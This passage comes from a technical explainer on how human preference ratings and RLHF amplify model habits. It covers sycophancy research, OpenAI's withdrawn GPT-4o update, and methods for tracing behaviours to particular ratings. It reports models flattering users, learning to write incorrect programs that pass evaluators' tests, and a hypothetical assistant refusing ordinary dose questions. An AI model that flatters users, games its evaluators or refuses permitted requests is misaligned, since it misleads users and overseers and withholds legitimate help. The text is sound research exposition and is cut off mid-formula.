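Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. The same reasoning works for any number of answers. The new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward:

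$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55–45 preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer over the other grow by a factor of about 7.4, so two answers that began equally likely end up at 88 to 12. With β at 0.05, they end up at 98 to 2.

| Raters' split | Reward difference | Model's split, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
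|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 55–45 | 88–12 | 98–2 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 60–40 | 98–2 | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on how often the starting model gave each answer. If it gave answer A only 1% of the time, the same 55–45 preference would raise A to 7% with β at 0.1 and to 36% with β at 0.05. An answer the starting model never gives stays at zero.

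*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when training makes a bad habit more common. (Its β is the inverse of the one here.) Light training makes the habit more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and the result can reverse.

For example, a user states a false belief, and the starting model corrects it half the time. The rest of the time, it gives one of five answers that agree with the user, each equally often. Raters prefer four of these to the correction by 55% to 45%, but 90% prefer the correction to the fifth, which is grossly flattering. This strong preference outweighs the four mild ones, so the agreeing answers have a lower average reward than the correction. With β at 10, agreement falls slightly, to 49%. With β at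 0.1, training nearly eliminates the fifth answer but makes the other four more common, and agreement rises to 86%.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the reward model learned from unlimited comparisons, that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and that training reaches the exact optimum for every prompt. In practice, developers have limited comparisons and computing power. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer also alters others. Stopping training early makes a habit weaker than the formula predicts, and errors in the reward model can produce habits that no rater preferred.

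The value of β also means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles all the rewards and doubles β, the optimum stays the same, so a β of 0.1 at one company may be a stronger push than 0.05 at another. The 88 to 12 figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular model.

Other methods also amplify preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula, rearranged to give the reward. Best-of-N has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If A always scores higher than an equally likely B, the user sees B only when every candidate is a B. With four candidates, this happens 6% of the time, whether raters preferred A by 51–49 or by 99–1.

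### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is a well-studied example. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing human comparisons, that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount. Shapira and colleagues report that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

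Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar tendency in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, sometimes as a tentative suggestion and sometimes as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections.

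The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N candidate answers. As N increased, sycophancy became more common where the reward favoured endorsement and less common where it favoured correction. A single overall rate can hide these opposite changes. The 128 scored answers came from a model told to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would have written without those instructions.

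In theory, a developer could prevent the increase by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would work but do not test it in training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such endorsements, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. If they are right, this would apply to Anthropic's early workers, who did both jobs, and to anyone who presses a thumbs-up button under a reply to their own question.

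### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

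Adding a new reward signal can change which answer a model is more likely to give. In a made-up example, the main reward scores a candid answer 0.30 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.60 higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs signal for 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.12. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. With β at 0.1 and two answers that started out equally likely, this change raises the flattering answer's share from 23% to 65%.

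Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company launched it because users had reacted well. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. If users liked flattery enough to reward it in training, they would probably like it in a test too. The testers' unease was independent evidence, although they gave no number to compare with the test results. In an earlier statement, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

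OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. The episode is good evidence that a combination of plausible training changes can make a model sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings in particular.

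OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Answers that convince raters without being right

Raters can also reward wrong answers when they don't notice the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no reward designed to be exploited. They had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then checked those judgments against known correct answers.

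On a programming task, the trained models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had devised. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Raters can cause this without wanting wrong programs, by rewarding programs whose faults they cannot find.

The same could happen in the health assistant example. Suppose one answer gives the right maximum dose in a dense paragraph, and another gives a wrong dose in a clear table. If raters can't tell which dose is correct and 60% prefer the table, training with β at 0.1 would raise the model's chance of giving the wrong answer from 50% to 98%. The developer would need raters who know the correct dose, or a reference answer for them to check against.

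Automatic checks help only to the extent that they test what matters. In the programming experiment, the evaluators ran tests, but the models learned to write incorrect programs that passed them.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Public votes can shape models even when no developer trains on them directly. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular there.

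In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in a public vote, but released a different version. The votes gave people little information about the version they could download. This case concerns which version Meta chose to show voters, so it doesn't establish how much either version had learned from votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the Arena has systematic problems. It suggests that some of them emerged gradually through design choices and concessions to certain large providers, and proposes changes that could restore trust.

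Selection can inflate a score even if voters judge every answer fairly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants in private and publishes only the best result. If chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. Readers of the leaderboard would need to know how many variants the developer tried.

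### Changing only the raters

Researchers can find out what raters contribute by training copies of one model on judgments from different groups and comparing the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

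Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. These modest effects came from changing only the raters.

Models trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants scored lower on emotional awareness, even though these participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might well seem more emotionally aware to those participants than to GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes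 the model, but one judge's scores can't establish which group's model is better.

Ali and colleagues also varied what they did with the ratings. All the methods below reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Keep every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | 0.198 |
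| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Some of these differences may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data. But averaging also leaves only one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the strength of raters' objections is useful information that a majority vote discards.

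Experiments that change only the written instructions are harder to find. To run one, a developer could randomly assign raters to two sets of instructions, give both groups the same pairs of answers, and train copies of a model on each group's choices. Repeating each training run would show how much the copies differ by chance. Until someone does this, the best evidence that instructions affect what a model says is indirect. Instructions change the ratings, and different ratings produce different models.

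### Changing only the labels

In a more drastic experiment, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and answers but reversed which answer counted as better. Their paper, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. In about half of OLMo 3's original comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote one answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the other. The larger model's answer always counted as better, without any judgment of the individual answers.

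The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. Before training on comparisons, the model switched to a wrong answer about 12% of the time. After training on the comparisons with their original labels, it switched 35% of the time. After training with the labels reversed, it switched 0.6% of the time.

Almost nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation, none showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection, and the preferred answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones. But of the two models that wrote the answers, Qwen3-32B gave in to mistaken objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model appears to have learned this difference from their ordinary answers. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the ratio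 between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

This suggests a risk for human ratings too, because a rater who picks the better-written answer may also be favouring invisible traits of the model that wrote it. Blank and colleagues did not test human raters, and the effect was less than half as strong when another model judged answers from a varied pool of 23 models. Developers will probably miss the problem if they only read the comparisons, but they can reduce the risk by drawing both answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

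### Does the habit come from pretraining?

Models could become sycophantic before they are trained on preference comparisons, which many researchers blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses, averaged across the three models.

| Test | Base model | After example answers | After comparisons | Final model |
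|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Gives overly supportive or indirect personal advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In two of the three tests, training on example answers made a much larger difference. Yang and colleagues estimate that the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as comparisons.

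These findings seem to conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, who saw OLMo 3's sycophancy rise from 12% to 32% after training on the full set of comparisons. On Yang and colleagues' objection test, the same model went from 60.5% to 63.8%. Yang and colleagues used open-ended mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, including citations, while Blank and colleagues used short factual questions and a single objection. The model may already have given in to forceful objections so often before the comparison stage that there was less room for an increase.

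Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families. When a prompt included a suggested answer, every base model already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly preserved such rankings, and in 196 of 200 comparisons the final model ranked two kinds of suggestion in the same order as its base model.

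Models mostly started giving in during a conversation after base training. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers, while every later version abandoned more of them than its base. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after training on example answers, and training on comparisons reduced this. In the OLMo 2 family, they gave in more at every later stage. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers disagreed partly because they had measured different things.

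Averages can also hide changes in which questions a model yields on. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 saved versions of 30 models. In most of the models, the average tendency to yield existed before training on example answers and comparisons, which then raised or lowered it. But those later stages mostly settled which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3, the version saved after training on comparisons removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions, while a related model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. A version saved so close to the end should resemble the final model, but the related model's poor prediction shows that a shared base does not determine where each model yields.

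### Experiments that would separate the two

Comparing training stages can't isolate the effect of ratings, because earlier stages may already reflect ratings of other models' outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that advanced models that had been through preference training wrote much of the example material. Even the base model may have been trained on assistant-like text. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3's tendency to yield to an opposing opinion more than doubled late in pretraining, when its developer added material containing instructions.

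In one useful experiment, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same answer pairs, using human raters' choices for the first, choices corrected by experts for the second, and random choices for the third. If only the first copy became more sycophantic, the raters' judgments would be the cause. If all three did, the cause would be the answers or the training method. Blank and colleagues did something close to this when they reversed the labels, but their labels didn't come from people.

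A second experiment could test the effect of the example answers. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on answers written by people, and another on answers to the same prompts from a model that had been through RLHF. The base model would have to be trained on text collected before chatbots were common. If both copies became equally sycophantic, feedback could not be the main source of the sycophancy. If only the copy trained on the model's answers became sycophantic, that would suggest that ratings collected for one model had affected another whose developer never used them.

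## Measuring what feedback rewards and which ratings caused a behaviour

Suppose the health assistant starts declining ordinary questions about painkillers, and its developer suspects the ratings. The developer could check whether raters generally preferred refusals across the whole dataset. It could also check whether particular ratings, perhaps from one rater or one week, caused the change. These checks need different methods, and a clear result from one may reveal nothing about the other.

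Reading 33,000 comparisons at one a minute would take a person about 14 working weeks. The reward model predicts raters' choices but doesn't explain them.

### From pairs of answers to named preferences

Researchers have usually picked a trait in advance, such as length or politeness, and tested whether raters liked it. This finds only preferences someone thought to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the traits in the data first and then tests them.

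The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a second list that represents how the answers differ. People can't interpret this second list because no single number in it stands for a recognisable trait.

To make the differences readable, Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a limited set of components called features. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active per pair. Because so few can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable difference, such as emoji use. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. For the ibuprofen answers, one feature might show that B refuses and another that A contains numbers.

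For each feature, a language model then reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes in a phrase how the two answers differ. To check the description, another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each pair fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass.

The last step is a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning:

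$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the model gives the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best match the raters' choices. A positive $\beta$ means answers with the feature win more often than others of the same length.

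Refusals tend to be short and raters often favour long answers, so a developer who leaves out the length term might conclude that raters dislike refusals when they only dislike short answers.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between *measurable preferences*, the ways answers in a dataset differ, and *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict raters' choices. If both answers in every pair recommend seeing a doctor, the ratings can't show whether raters like that advice, however many people the developer hires.

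Two of the datasets they studied show how much this depends on where the answers come from. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice or recommend practical steps.

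A developer can find out which preferences its answers can be used to measure before collecting any ratings, because the autoencoder and the naming step use only the answers. If the developer of the health assistant wants to know how raters weigh directness against caution, it can check that its pairs of answers vary in both before paying anyone to compare them.

### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. Two are PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the comparisons used for Tülu 3. The table gives some of the results for the other five: LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) and a Reddit collection that treats the comment with far more upvotes as the winner. Each result is the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

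| Dataset | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Giving advice without first asking for clarification (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps over advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on environmental sustainability (−34) |
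| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement over guidance (+10) | |

When a request was harmful, HH-RLHF raters tended to choose the answer that refused, whereas refusing was the most heavily penalised feature in LMArena. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often beside an unsafe answer that the voter preferred.

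LMArena's voters may have judged differently from Anthropic's workers because of the setting, not because they have worse values. The voters typed whatever they liked into a public website and may have been annoyed when a model declined, whereas the workers were doing a paid job that included judging harmlessness. A developer that pools the two datasets trains its reward model on contradictory judgments of similar answers. Depending on how many comparisons come from each dataset, the preferences may cancel out or one may prevail.

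The researchers tested how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture by using the features to predict the raters' choices and comparing the results with those of a trained reward model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the five datasets in the table, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766.

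On average across those datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF. A developer that found nothing alarming in HH-RLHF's features would still know little about most of what a reward model learns from that dataset.

Movva and colleagues had an independent check on their features because some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is moderate support, since a model judged the matches and people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

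Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. The health assistant's developer could use the method to learn that raters like tables, but probably not that they overlooked a wrong dose in one.

An accurate description of what raters penalised can still mislead readers about why. In Community Alignment, sustainability carried a 34-point penalty, seemingly because raters found it irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended thrift shops and renting. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the raters placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability in general,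 including when a user asks about it.

Averages can also hide a minority. Community Alignment's raters generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. This preference varied more from person to person than any other. The estimate required ratings with rater identifiers, so a developer that deletes the identifiers couldn't repeat it.

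### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues then tried to correct LMArena's votes against refusals. They trained a reward model on the original votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other questions.

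This is better evidence that the votes mattered than the regression, because the researchers changed the votes and observed the effect. However, they tested a reward model and did not train an assistant with it. The score of 46.2% is still low for a model meant to recognise safe answers.

Reversing a vote replaces the voter's judgment with the developer's, which is reasonable for raters in Coyne's extension role but not in his authority role. Reversing votes also affects LMArena's public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the scores with the 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

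### Rules from a few dozen comparisons

A developer with only a small set of ratings could use *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which works through prompts alone. It reverses Constitutional AI by starting with judgments and looking for a short list of written principles that would reproduce them.

A language model reads each comparison and generates rules that might explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining rule to the comparisons, and the rules that best match the raters' choices form the final list.

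In one test, researchers reversed the choices in a set of human comparisons, so that the worse answer was usually labelled as better. Without any rules, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With rules derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of choices it had not seen. The rules therefore contained information about the data, since GPT-4o usually chose the opposite answer without them.

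The test is less informative about whether the rules are right when the model already picks the same answers as the raters without them, because it will still do so when given mediocre rules. Several different lists of rules may also fit the same choices equally well.

This method is attractive for comparing groups because it can work with small samples. In PRISM, participants from one region had ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, and nobody had explained why. From 30 comparisons, the method produced rules that favoured concise answers. The researchers had too few comparisons to set some aside for testing the rules, so concision is a plausible explanation that needs checking with more participants. Findeis and colleagues warn that when several explanations fit the data, someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice about a group.

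On larger datasets, the method's results broadly matched those of Movva and colleagues. When a rule about favouring neutrality over information applied, PRISM's raters chose the neutral answer 58% of the time, compared with 41% for LMArena's voters.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking ten preferences from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI. The rules tended to be general, such as one about answering directly with specifics, and none covered the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the rules did better when both lists were used together to predict the same choices. The two methods identify somewhat different preferences, so a developer could reasonably run both.

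### Counting values in the text

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values appear in training data. They drew up seven categories from the philosophical literature, including "information seeking", "duty and accountability" and "justice and rights". Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand. The team used these labels to train a classifier, which sorted the rest of that dataset and two others. People who checked 500 of its classifications agreed with 84% of them.

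Practical information and knowledge dominated all three datasets. Justice and rights came last, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF and less than 0.2% of the others. A developer building an assistant for legal advice might take this as a reason to collect more examples about rights.

However, this method shows almost nothing about what raters reward. In HH-RLHF, the classifier put 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge, and it put equal shares of both under justice. The two texts in each pair are identical until the final answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each, so its inputs probably often differed little or not at all. If the health assistant's data were full of conversations about wellbeing, that category would score highly even if raters always chose the callous reply.

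Hand labelling also let Obi and colleagues find unethical answers that raters had preferred, which an overall count would not have revealed. One of these answers went along with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

### Removing ratings and training again

None of these methods can identify which ratings made the developer's assistant refuse. The most direct way to find out is to remove the suspect ratings, retrain the assistant and compare the results.

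Suppose the developer has 100 comparisons of the same two answers. One rater supplied 20 of them and chose A every time, while the others split 40 to 40. With all 100 comparisons, the vote is 60 to 40, and the reward for A is 0.41 higher than for B. Without that rater, the vote is even and the difference is 0. The rater's influence on the difference is therefore the full 0.41.

The developer should also remove 20 comparisons at random as a control. This would leave a vote of about 48 to 32, and the reward difference would stay near 0.41. If the random removal changed the model as much as removing the rater did, the smaller amount of data would be the likely cause of both changes.

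The result also depends on what replaces the ratings. Removing the rater's 20 votes gives a difference of 0, but reversing them gives a vote of 40 to 60 and a difference of −0.41. A report that a rater "changed the reward by 0.8" could be correct for a reversal but twice the actual change for a removal, so the developer has to say which it did.

Retraining a real model takes a lot of compute, and finding the influence of every comparison in a dataset of 100,000 this way would take 100,000 training runs. Another obstacle is that the outcome of training varies with the random numbers it uses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model five times on the same data. Its accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

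If training runs vary independently by that much, a developer would need about 46 runs with some ratings and 46 without them to distinguish a half-point change in accuracy from chance (at two standard errors). A single rating will usually have a far smaller effect. Retraining is therefore practical only for large groups of ratings, such as all those from one rater, from one contractor or collected under one version of the instructions, and only if the developer recorded which ratings belong to which group.

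### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points that distort a fit. The formula is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The symbol $f$ stands for whatever the developer wants to explain, such as the difference in reward between two answers. The other parts are:

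- $\nabla \ell_i$, the slope of the penalty for comparison $i$, which gives the direction and strength of that comparison's effect on the model's weights
- $H$, the curvature of the average penalty over all comparisons, which determines how far the weights move in response
- $\nabla f$, the change in $f$ when the weights move

The result is the rate at which $f$ changes as comparison $i$ gains weight. Each of the $n$ comparisons counts for $1/n$ of the average, so removing comparison $i$ changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$.

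The 100 ibuprofen comparisons give a case small enough to work out by hand. The only adjustable number is the reward difference, which is also what the developer wants to explain, so $\nabla f$ is 1. At a vote of 60 to 40, the model gives A a 0.6 chance of winning. The slope of the penalty for a vote for A is then −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The influence of one vote for A is

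$$\mathcal{I} = -1 \times \frac{1}{0.24} \times (-0.4) \approx 1.67$$

The formula predicts that removing 20 of the 100 votes will change the reward difference by −0.2 × 1.67, or about −0.333, taking it from 0.405 to about 0.07. Retraining without those votes gives a difference of exactly 0.

The estimate is close but not exact because the formula uses the slope and curvature at 60 to 40, and both change as the votes are removed. For a single vote, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0167, and the true fall is 0.0168. Influence functions are therefore more reliable for estimating the effect of removing one rating than of removing all of a prolific rater's ratings.

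The same calculation shows that votes for the less popular answer have more influence. A vote for B has an influence of −2.5, which is 1.5 times as large as that of a vote for A, and in the opposite direction. The model already predicts that most raters will choose A, so one more vote for A changes the fit less. A careless rater who often picks the unpopular answer can therefore do more damage per vote than one who usually agrees with the majority.

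A real reward model has millions of adjustable numbers, and the curvature is a table with a row and a column for each. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained about 42 million of these numbers, so the table would have had almost two quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation that avoids the table, then compressed the slopes, which cut storage for 100,000 comparisons from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes and computing time from 28.8 hours to 11.1.

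The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best fit, which is rarely true of a neural network. Computing the exact influences for a model of this size would take too much computation, so Min and colleagues judged the estimates by whether they could be used to find bad labels.

### Finding bad labels with influence functions

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed some of the labels to imitate biased raters. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer in one version, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer in another. They then trained reward models on the altered data and tried to find the reversed labels.

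To do this, they needed a validation set of trusted comparisons. For the length experiment, they collected 2,629 pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which raters had preferred the less sycophantic one. They then used the influence function to estimate how each training comparison affected the reward model's errors on these pairs. They treated the training comparisons that increased the errors most as the most likely causes.

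The table shows how well this separated reversed labels from the rest, again measured by AUC.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's overall uncertainty | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set (better of two measures) | 0.582 | 0.560 |

At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024. Newer models might narrow or close that gap.

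A method with an AUC of 0.8 still produces many false alarms when bad labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, Min and colleagues' method would also flag about a third of the labels that weren't reversed. Out of 15,000 comparisons, it would flag about 5,500, of which roughly 790, or one in seven, would be reversed. For sycophancy, about one in sixteen flagged labels would be reversed. Some of the other flagged labels may have been wrong in the original data, but a developer that deleted everything flagged would lose thousands of good ratings. The scores are better used to decide which comparisons a person should read first.

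A survey of the unaltered data suggests the same conclusion. People examined the 100 comparisons that the length test ranked as most harmful, along with 100 chosen at random.

| Verdict | Flagged by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 47 | 13 |
| Correct label | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

Reading the flagged comparisons was therefore more than three times as productive as reading random ones. But reversing all 100 automatically would have made 38 correct labels wrong. A label counted as wrong here when later readers disagreed with the original rater. Raters commonly disagree about a quarter of the time, so some of the 47 may be legitimate differences of opinion.

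Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the comparisons with the worst scores and retrained the models. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on pairs where raters had preferred the less sycophantic answer, but fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where they had preferred the more sycophantic one. Sometimes the more agreeable answer is better, and a correction aimed only at sycophancy makes the model less accurate in those cases.

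Their retraining results for length are harder to interpret because the reward model was only about as accurate as guessing, even with the original labels. It was right on 59% of the pairs won by the shorter answer and 42% of those won by the longer one, or 49% of all pairs. The correction shifted the model's preference towards short answers, but we can't infer from this how it would affect a more accurate model.

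The validation set largely determines what the method can find. Min and colleagues got good results with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but when they took the comparisons from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The set must also represent the fault in question. For the health assistant, a general collection of good answers might not reveal which ratings taught it to refuse, so the developer would do better with pairs in which a pharmacist preferred a direct, correct answer to a needless refusal.

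Influence scores might also help raters improve. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert and a novice different priorities, such as how much accuracy should count against length. The expert labelled 432 pairs and the novice 8,218. They used the influence of the novice's labels on the expert's pairs to adjust the novice's priorities, and agreement between the raters rose by 15.8% from about 73%. Both raters were formulas that scored each quality of an answer identically, so nobody yet knows whether a person could use such scores to rate better.

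### Changing how much each comparison counts

Wang and colleagues use a related measure called susceptibility. They take many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and record two things for each copy: how well it fits a particular training comparison, and how well it does on a test. If the copies that fit the comparison better also tend to do better on the test, giving that comparison more weight should improve the test result. In symbols, the susceptibility of a test penalty $f$ to comparison $i$ is

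$$\chi_i(f) = -\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ \ell_i - L)$$

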